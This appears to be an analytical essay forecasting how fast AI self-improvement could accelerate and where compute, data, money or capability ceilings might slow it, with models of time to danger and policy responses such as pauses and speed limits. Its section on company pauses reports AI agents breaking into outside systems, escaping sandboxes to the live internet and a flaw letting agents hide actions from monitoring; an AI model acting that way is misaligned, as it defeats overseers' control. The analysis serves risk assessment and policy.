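Random error does not explain the disagreement. Even with the larger of Whitfill and Wu's two margins of error, the 95% range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and below about 0.7 for the second. Neither range includes 1, the value that separates the two cases. More data of the same kind would make both estimates more precise but would not show which definition is right.

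A weakness in the data affects the second estimate most. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run and puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it changed.

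Even if σ is below 1, the bottleneck could be a long way off. With equal weights and fixed compute, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort at most twofold if σ is 0.5, 16-fold if it is 0.8 and 512-fold if it is 0.9. In practice compute can grow, because revenue from better AI pays for more chips as long as manufacturers can supply them.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest how companies could help settle this. The best experiment would randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

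### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the loop to change as it runs. AI helps more with some parts of model-building than with others, so progress might accelerate for a time and then stall, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

Amdahl's law is one reason the gains are limited. If training a model involves two steps that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, the whole process can never become more than twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can yield at most a factor of two.

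Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

METR used a similar task that left much less room for improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. A further 1% took a person about 16 hours, including time spent on failed ideas. METR started six AI models from a record set in March 2026 and gave them budgets of up to $10,000, but The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions. Kirgis and colleagues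 mention that agents from another group, Prime Intellect, reportedly beat the human baseline in the same contest, so the result may depend on how researchers set up the agents.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples, building on the complaint that AI gets only the low-hanging fruit. A new model with a longer reach would pick quickly at first and then slow down. A company that released one every few months might see a series of small S-curves, and the early part of each would look like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

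Progress could also accelerate in the work that improves AI without accelerating elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones contribute to the self-improvement loop. They tend to be skills that a computer can check, such as programming and much of mathematics, which are also the skills that most AI tests measure. A sharp acceleration on those tests could therefore be real even if AI's judgement or ability to learn on the job kept improving at the old pace. This separation might not last, because an AI that was very good at searching for algorithms could find one that learns from far less data, which would help with almost everything.

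## Where the limits to AI progress may lie

Two kinds of limit could slow AI progress. A limit on capability, such as the best software that could run on a given chip, slows growth as AI approaches it. A limit on inputs, such as the money and electricity available for training, slows growth when the supply stops growing, however capable AI is then.

Suppose capability is 1 today and doubles every year. With a ceiling of about 1,000, a logistic curve would reach its inflection point in ten years. If there were no ceiling but the chip supply stopped growing in ten years, growth would slow at about the same time. Now suppose self-improvement cuts the doubling time to six months. The ceiling would slow growth after five years, at the same capability as before. The chip shortage would still arrive in ten years, but by then capability would have reached about a million instead of a thousand. A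 coming shortage is therefore less reassuring if the self-improvement loop is getting stronger.

A ceiling ends growth, but a shortage usually only slows it. Ord also describes limits on speed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If capability can grow by no more than a fixed amount each year, its curve becomes a straight line. If it can grow by no more than a fixed percentage each year, which a minimum generation time can cause, the curve becomes exponential.

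### Ord's six ceilings

Ord lists six points at which AI progress could stop. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts, could lose a game stacked against it, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.

The next limit is the most intelligence that the available resources can support. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. The reachable volume grows with the cube of time, so a civilisation that had been expanding for 1,000 years would need another 260 to double its resources. Both limits follow from logic or physics, but they are much too high to affect a forecast for this century.

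Two lower limits apply only to particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use the chips it runs on inefficiently. A new technology could get past either limit, which is how stacked S-curves keep growth going.

Training data could set a fifth limit. Existing data contain little about skills that people cannot put into words, or about knowledge that depends on context. This would probably hold back some abilities but not others. Ord doubts that present methods would succeed, even with unlimited computing power, in areas where no program can rate the answers.

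The last possibility is that self-improvement stalls before any of these, because of some weakness in the AI that started it. An AI might be able to speed up ordinary research, for example, but never find the idea needed to build its successor. An intelligence explosion might end far below the near-omniscience that Ord says people often imagine, and two explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels.

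The limits most likely to matter soon are the hardest to locate. Nobody knows how good a neural network can get, and a stall caused by a particular system's weaknesses may be impossible to predict before that system exists.

### What the human brain shows about the limits

The human brain shows that at least its own abilities are possible. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning everything an adult knows takes about 10²⁴ operations. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023. Because AI still did not outperform people in every area, Erdil concludes that its algorithms remained worse than the brain's in many of them.

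If the estimate is right, software can be made at least as efficient as the brain. It might be made much more efficient, because brains had to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. But researchers can know that a better algorithm exists without knowing how to find it.

Erdil tries to estimate the chance that AI developers will find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's by 2030. Evolution found the brain's algorithm using at most 10⁴⁵ useful operations, a limit set by thermodynamics. AI developers had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil treats each factor of ten between their total and 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to bring success, and he expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. That growth covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives a chance of up to 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model. But he says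 the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running it.

The result depends heavily on the upper bound. If researchers needed at most 10³⁵ operations and had already used 10³⁰, the same method would give 60%. Researchers might need far less computation than evolution because they can reason about what to try next, while evolution searched blindly. Erdil's calculation is a useful argument against ruling out human-level AI in the near future, but it can't show when progress will slow.

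### How far a software explosion could go

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, is the most direct attempt to include a software ceiling in a forecast. Their scenario begins when AI can do all the research needed to improve AI. To isolate the effect of software, they ask how far it could improve without more computing power. The answer depends mainly on the initial speed-up in research, the returns ratio r, and how far software is from its limit.

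The researchers use the brain's efficiency as a reference point and then add possible gains beyond it. To estimate those gains, they interviewed people about ways to improve on the brain, asked them to guess how large each improvement might be, and had others review the answers.

Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that such an explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Progress is measured in years at the recent pace, including gains from growing computing power.

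Each year of recent progress has been worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, so three years of it would require software to become about a thousand times as efficient, and ten years would require a ten-billion-fold gain. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, matching the brain's 10²⁴ would make training 10,000 times as efficient. That is enough for three years of progress, but ten years would require a further million-fold gain beyond the brain's efficiency, so in this example the case for ten years depends mostly on the interviews.

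In reply to a comment, one of the researchers called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative". He agreed that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range in the model, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. If the range also extended downwards, an early stall would become more likely.

Whether the distance matters much depends on r. Returns shrink as software nears its limit, because less and less remains to be improved. Suppose that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. With λ, the gain from adding researchers, at 0.6 as before, the pace of software progress would peak at these multiples of its starting pace:

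| r at the start | Limit a millionfold away | Limit a trillionfold away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Slows from the start | Slows from the start |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 | 3.6 | 13 |

If r starts at 1.2, progress hardly accelerates, even with a trillionfold improvement still possible, because r falls below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings. If r starts at 2, it stays above 1 for half of them, and the distance to the limit makes a large difference. A forecaster could therefore learn more about the chance of an explosion by measuring r well than by putting the same effort into locating the limit. But the table depends on r falling steadily. If r stayed high until software was close to its limit, as in the delayed damping of Sandberg and colleagues, progress would keep accelerating for much longer.

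Progress could also be very fast without accelerating. Algorithms account for roughly a third of recent progress, so software alone would have to improve about nine times as fast as usual to deliver three years' progress in one. If full automation raised the pace of software improvement ninefold on the first day and the pace then stayed constant for a year, software would still deliver three years' progress in that year.

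Even after software reached its limit, AI progress could continue through better chips and more of them. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes separate feedback loops in which AI improves software, designs better chips and helps to make more of them. The last two are slower because factories take years to build.

### When power, chips, data and money run short

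Shortages of inputs are easier to date than ceilings. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, overestimating the available supply of power or chips tenfold makes the predicted date of a shortage only 20 months too late.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030. The last column of the table shows when growth of fourfold a year, counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, would reach that size:

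| Limiting input | Largest run, compared with GPT-4 | Date at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 10,000 times | Late 2029 |
| Chip manufacturing | 50,000 times | Early 2031 |
| Training data | 80,000 times | Mid-2031 |
| Signal delays within the computer | 1,000,000 times | Early 2033 |

Epoch concluded that growth at this pace could probably continue to the end of the decade. Erdil's figure of a thousandfold increase in total computation by 2030 implies slightly slower growth, a little over threefold a year.

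The main limits on chip supply were two late steps in production, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins it to processors. Companies can build more capacity for both, so these steps limit how fast chip supply can grow rather than how large it can get. The same is true of power stations and transmission lines.

The data estimate is the least certain of the four. It includes images and video, and it is unclear how much models can learn from these that they can't learn from text. A shortage of human-written text could also slow progress in some fields while barely affecting mathematics and programming, where models can learn from their own attempts.

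Money may run out around the same time as power. Annual AI spending of about 15 times the Apollo programme's peak is very roughly half a per cent of the world's output. If it doubled every year, it would pass 5% in a little over three years and 100% in under eight. Growth at that pace must therefore end within several years, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. It could end sooner if investors lose confidence, but that is much harder to predict.

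If budgets stopped growing but chips kept getting 40% more powerful for the same price each year, computing power would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of four- to fivefold. If algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would then rise by about 7 or 8 points a year, roughly its pace before April 2024, instead of 15. The slowdown would be sharper if a lack of chips for experiments also held back algorithms.

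Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, earlier than the limits in Epoch's study would require. One possible cause is that computing power for reinforcement learning can no longer grow much faster than total computing power.

Enough is known about the shortages of power, chips and money to conclude that growth in computing power will probably slow around 2030, give or take a few years. It is much harder to predict from them how capable AI will be by then.

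### Pauses that companies choose

People can also slow AI before any shortage forces them to. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in August 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI went further in September, suspending training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It also had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, and some escaped and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

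OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, with internet access barred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

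Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different delay in an essay on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (UNN, 2026, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*).

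These pauses are too short to set progress back much. At 15 points a year, the Epoch index rises by about half a point in 11 days and 1.7 points in six weeks, both less than the two-point gap between the best two models in September. These figures probably overstate the progress lost to a pause, because other research can continue while one training run waits.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The blog adds that a document Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. It also says the company released new models in September and November as planned. The delay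 therefore affects a future model and might not show in the capability curve until well into 2027.

### Rules that would limit the loop

Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Such a rule sets a minimum generation time. Suppose each turn of the loop raises capability by 20%, so that doubling takes 3.8 turns. Even if AI could do all the remaining work instantly, a 14-day wait would keep the doubling time above 53 days, a 60-day wait above seven and a half months, and a 90-day wait above 11 months.

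In practice the rule would be weaker. The previous model could keep doing research during the wait, and developers could save up improvements for a bigger step with each new model. For a company whose turns take six months, 14 extra days lengthen them by only 8%. The rule would matter most if turns became very short, but developers would then also be most tempted to break it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI does not say where the limits should be, and it expects them to rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

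OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Lower is better, but no model can reach a perplexity of one on ordinary writing, because what people write is not fully predictable. Perplexity must therefore level off even if other abilities keep growing. Training by trial and error can also make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of text. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss some dangerous abilities.

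Competition makes all of these limits hard to keep. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether other companies follow comparable standards. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He thinks a complete stop would be neither feasible nor desirable.

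Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, thinks a lead of that size is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

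## Whether danger would arrive before the slowdown

Pauses and speed limits would matter less if AI slowed down by itself before it became dangerous. A simple model shows how much time a natural slowdown could add. In the model, capability is 1 today, and some harm becomes possible at 100, the danger level D. Without a slowdown, capability would double every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizon. These numbers are only illustrative. A hundredfold rise from a time horizon of 16 hours would give 1,600 hours, most of a working year, and nobody knows whether an AI system with that horizon would be dangerous.

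### The time to danger on a logistic curve

On a logistic curve, the ratio of the level reached to the room left below the ceiling, y/(L − y), grows exponentially and never slows. Today it is 1/(L − 1), because the present level is 1. When capability reaches the danger level, it is D/(L − D). Dividing the later value by the earlier one gives the factor by which the ratio has to grow, and the base-2 logarithm of that factor is the time to danger, measured in doublings:

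log₂[D(L − 1)/(L − D)]

At four months per doubling, the results are:

| Ceiling L | Months to the danger level | Months to the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | – |
| 1,000 | 27.2 | 39.9 |
| 200 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| 110 | 40.4 | 27.1 |
| 100 or less | Never | 26.5 or less |

A ceiling ten times the danger level delays the danger by only 18 days, and a ceiling twice the danger level delays it by about four months. A one-year delay requires a ceiling no more than 14% above the danger level, and a two-year delay requires one less than 2% above it.

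A logistic ceiling therefore tends either to prevent a harm or to delay it only slightly. A forecaster with no idea where the ceiling is might treat every factor of ten between 1 and 1,000,000 as equally likely. The ceiling would then have a one-in-three chance of being too low for the harm ever to become possible, and a 62% chance of delaying the harm by less than four months. The chance of a delay longer than a year would be about 1%. The one-in-three figure depends heavily on the chosen range, but the chance of a long delay stays small for any wide range.

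The growth rate affects the timing much more than a distant ceiling does. If capability doubled every seven months, as METR's time horizon did on average after 2019, it would reach the danger level after 46.5 months even without a ceiling. That is 20 months later than with a four-month doubling time. A logistic ceiling would have to be at about 103 to add the same delay to the four-month case.

### Growth that slows from the start

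These results depend on logistic damping, which is weak until capability gets close to the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues write the Gompertz curve, on which growth fades much earlier, as

y = L exp(−αe^(−βt))

where α sets the starting level and β sets how quickly growth fades. If the present level is 1, α is ln L. The growth rate is then proportional to ln(L/y), so it falls by the same amount with every doubling. With T for the initial doubling time, the time to danger is

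T × log₂ L × ln[ln L / ln(L/D)]

With a ceiling of 1,000 and a doubling time of four months, the Gompertz curve takes 4 × 9.97 × ln 3, or about 44 months, to reach the danger level, compared with 27 months for the logistic curve. Even a Gompertz ceiling of a million delays the danger by almost six months, and a ceiling of 200 delays it by three years. Someone who believes in this kind of damping can reasonably expect even a distant ceiling to delay the danger.

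But the slowdown would soon be visible. With a ceiling of 1,000, capability would reach these levels:

| Time from now | Exponential | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| 2 years | 64 | 60 | 23 |
| 3 years | 512 | 339 | 61 |

After two years, capability on the Gompertz curve is about a third of the exponential's, and its doubling time has lengthened from four months to more than seven. The danger level is still 20 months away. On the logistic curve, capability after two years is only 6% below the exponential's, and the danger level is three months away.

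AI progress so far does not look like the Gompertz curve. If AI had followed this particular curve for the past two years, the doubling time of METR's time horizon would have been just over two months in late 2024 and would have lengthened since. METR instead estimates that growth has been faster since 2024 than before. A Gompertz curve could have begun more recently, for example with reasoning models, but growth should then slow noticeably within a year or two.

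### When an input runs out on a fixed date

A shortage of chips or money would instead slow growth on a particular date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the effect by assuming that the growth rate of the time horizon changes in proportion to the growth rate of computing power. It projects that OpenAI's computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028.

Suppose computing power now grows fourfold a year and will grow only 1.4-fold once budgets stop rising. The rule then cuts the growth rate of capability by about three quarters, and the doubling time lengthens from four months to about 16. In the model without a ceiling, the danger level would otherwise arrive in month 26.6:

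- **If the shortage begins in month 12,** capability is at 8, and danger arrives in month 70.
- **If it begins in month 24,** capability is at 64, and danger arrives in month 34.
- **If it begins in month 27 or later,** it comes too late to delay the danger.

If the count starts in December 2026, the model reaches its danger level in February 2029. A shortage delays the danger by three months for each month it begins before that date. A slowdown in 2028 would therefore delay the danger, but a power shortage in late 2029 would come too late.

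The rule probably overestimates the delay. It predicts that progress would stop completely if computing power stopped growing, which leaves out any independent contribution from better algorithms. If AI systems were improving the algorithms, progress would slow less than the rule predicts.

A shortage also delays some harms much longer than others. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds a longer delay for tasks that AI must complete 80% of the time than for the same tasks at 50%. The 80% horizon, the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, is shorter, so more of its remaining growth comes after the slowdown. Suppose it is a fifth of the 50% horizon and the shortage begins in month 24. A harm that requires 50% reliability is then delayed by about eight months, and one that requires 80% by three years.

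Criminals who can attack thousands of companies may need only a low success rate, while an AI system trying to escape human control may need a high one because a single mistake could expose it. Shortages late in the S-curve might therefore delay an escape more than they delay cybercrime.

### Danger levels that AI has already reached

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it confirmed that rating on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

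A model is Critical if, without step-by-step human help, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, again without such help, when given only a general goal. In tests by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that was triggered when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

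If hacking ability also doubled every four months, the seven months between the two ratings would put the Critical threshold only about three times as high as the High threshold. This estimate is very rough, because the dates show when OpenAI assigned the ratings rather than when its models first passed the thresholds.

Other capabilities are at different stages. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry. It is also the first model OpenAI has released externally that is High in AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) adds that a related model, GPT-6.2 Sol, got the same ratings as Astra in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but fell short of High in self-improvement.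 Thezvi doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology but is not confident.

Anthropic's policy requires extra safety measures when the company sees AI double the normal pace of progress, or expects it to. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might be approaching this threshold, and eight days later it said they should treat it as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo. Reaching the threshold does not mean that Claude can improve itself without people.

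A single danger level of 100 is too simple for these cases. With a logistic ceiling of 200, a harm at level 10 would arrive about a week later than without a ceiling, and a harm at level 1,000 would never arrive.

A model can also cross a company's risk threshold without causing harm. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In its tests of attempts to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in 12, although OpenAI adds further filters and restricts access to the most advanced capabilities. OpenAI both defined the threshold and assessed its own safeguards, so outsiders have limited grounds for confidence that the safeguards are adequate or that they are inadequate.

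Even if the best models stopped improving today, the danger from hacking could keep growing, because other developers would catch up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months. People can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. If the same lag applies to hacking, a slowdown at the frontier would do little to stop existing abilities from spreading.

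### How much warning a bend would give

If people wait until AI visibly slows before deciding how worried to be, the danger could arrive first. In the logistic model with a ceiling of 1,000, growth reaches its inflection point almost 13 months after the danger level. The inflection point comes before the danger level only if the ceiling is less than twice that level, and people might need several more months to recognise that growth has passed the inflection point.

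Capability would fall slightly below its original exponential before the inflection point, but this gives useful warning only if the ceiling is fairly close. By the y/L rule, the shortfall is 10% when capability reaches 10% of its ceiling. That happens about a year before capability reaches the danger level if the ceiling is 200, but only at the danger level if the ceiling is 1,000.

Outsiders also learn about capability gains late. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation covered three internal Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had released none of them when METR published its findings on 5 November. If capability doubles every four months and companies wait four months to release a model, the newest public model is half as capable as the developer's newest internal one.

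A faster pace would shorten all these intervals, even if the curve kept its shape. Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI's help might turn A(t), the trajectory people would produce alone, into A(10t), which gives a decade of ordinary progress every year. In the model without a ceiling, the danger level would then arrive in 81 days instead of 26.6 months. A nearby ceiling of 110 would delay the danger by only six weeks instead of 14 months.

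Ord also worries about the size of the jumps between models. At the original pace, a company on a four-month schedule would release models at levels 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 before it passed 100, which would give people six chances to learn from weaker systems. If progress were ten times as fast and the schedule stayed the same, the first new model would already be at 1,024.

Chan and colleagues use central estimates of the returns ratio r between 1.2 and 1.9, taken from three areas of AI research. They estimate that if AI did all the research, r stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. None of these conditions is certain. People still direct the research, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed.

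How much a speed-up would harm safety depends on whether defences can speed up too. In cybersecurity, AI can find and repair flaws as well as exploit them, so defenders might keep pace. Defence is harder in biology. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the danger might arrive more slowly than the capability. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general. New technologies would still need experiments, materials and legal approval. AI could also speed up safety research. These are good reasons to expect more time before some harms, but cyberattacks don't require factories or regulatory approval.

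### Preparing too early or too late

Preparing too early wastes money and may delay useful technology. Preparing too late leaves people exposed to the harm. Suppose each month of being ready too early costs e, each month of being unprepared after the danger arrives costs l, and F is the chance that the danger has arrived by a given date. Waiting one more month then saves e with probability 1 − F and costs l with probability F. Waiting stops being worthwhile when

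F = e/(e + l)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, society should be ready by the date when there is a 10% chance that the danger has arrived.

If the ceiling in the model is far away and the doubling time is equally likely to be anything from four to 12 months, the danger arrives between month 27 and month 80, with a middle estimate of month 53. There is a 10% chance that it arrives by month 32. To be ready by then, preparation that takes two years has to start in month 8, when capability has risen at most fourfold. At that point a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is less than half a per cent below the exponential, so nobody could have told which curve AI was following.

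Two people with the same forecast can disagree about when to act. Someone who thinks being late is no worse than being early should aim to be ready by the middle estimate, which is 21 months later than the target for someone who thinks being late is nine times worse. The formula also assumes that each month of being late does the same amount of harm, which fits cybercrime better than a permanent loss of control over AI. The case for starting early is stronger if the harm is irreversible. But if the ceiling is below the danger level, the preparation is unnecessary and wastes resources for as long as people maintain it.

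### Acting before the shape of the curve is known

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to prepare plans now and activate them as evidence comes in, mainly because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. They propose emergency plans for a loss of control, ways to check that rivals keep to an agreement, and better medical defences against engineered diseases.

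OpenAI's handling of Astra is a small example of this approach. The company had already defined the Critical level, so within a day of concluding internally that Astra might have reached it, the company could announce this publicly. It also tightened its safeguards before confirming the rating more than three weeks later, rather than leaving the model under weaker controls until it was certain.

The case against acting early is strongest when the action would slow AI progress. A delay would postpone the benefits of AI, and Chan and colleagues think these could include medical cures arriving years or decades sooner. A government might also misuse its powers, for instance by restricting every company except one it favours. The need for drastic measures is uncertain too. In CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun points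 out that years of attempts to have models improve new AI systems have brought minor gains rather than big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, replies that companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps.

Companies have little reason to act alone. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for slower progress and urged people to "make wise use of the time we gain", as quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed his call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. According to Observer,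 Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with payments running until 2045. Commitments of that size make slowing down more expensive the longer a company waits.

Considering the measures separately removes some of this disagreement. If the ceiling turns out to be below the danger level, stopping development for years would do more harm than good, while a reporting requirement would do little harm. If the ceiling is high, the reports would provide information that people will need. Ord has proposed such a requirement, under which leading laboratories would report their generation times.

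Suppose that in the model each turn of the self-improvement loop doubles capability, and the time per turn falls from four months to two. A report would show the change two months later, after the first short turn. Capability would take four months to reach twice the level on the old trend, and even that gap is within the uncertainty of METR's individual estimates. At the new pace, the danger level would be a little over 13 months away, so two extra months of warning would be worth having.

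Generation times can also mislead because they do not show how much each turn improves the model. A company could keep its turns at four months and make much larger gains in each. Companies could also define a turn in ways that suit them. Developers can improve an existing model without repeating pretraining, so a figure for pretraining alone would miss some of the gains. Chan and colleagues would add data on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, which would make estimates of r more reliable.

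Ord also mentions a speed limit on capability, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider one. Such a limit would work without a forecast of the curve. If capability could rise by no more than 10% a month, a hundredfold increase would take at least 48 months, whatever the ceiling and however strong the self-improvement loop. But regulators would need a measure of capability on which a 10% increase was meaningful, and they would have to test companies' unreleased models.
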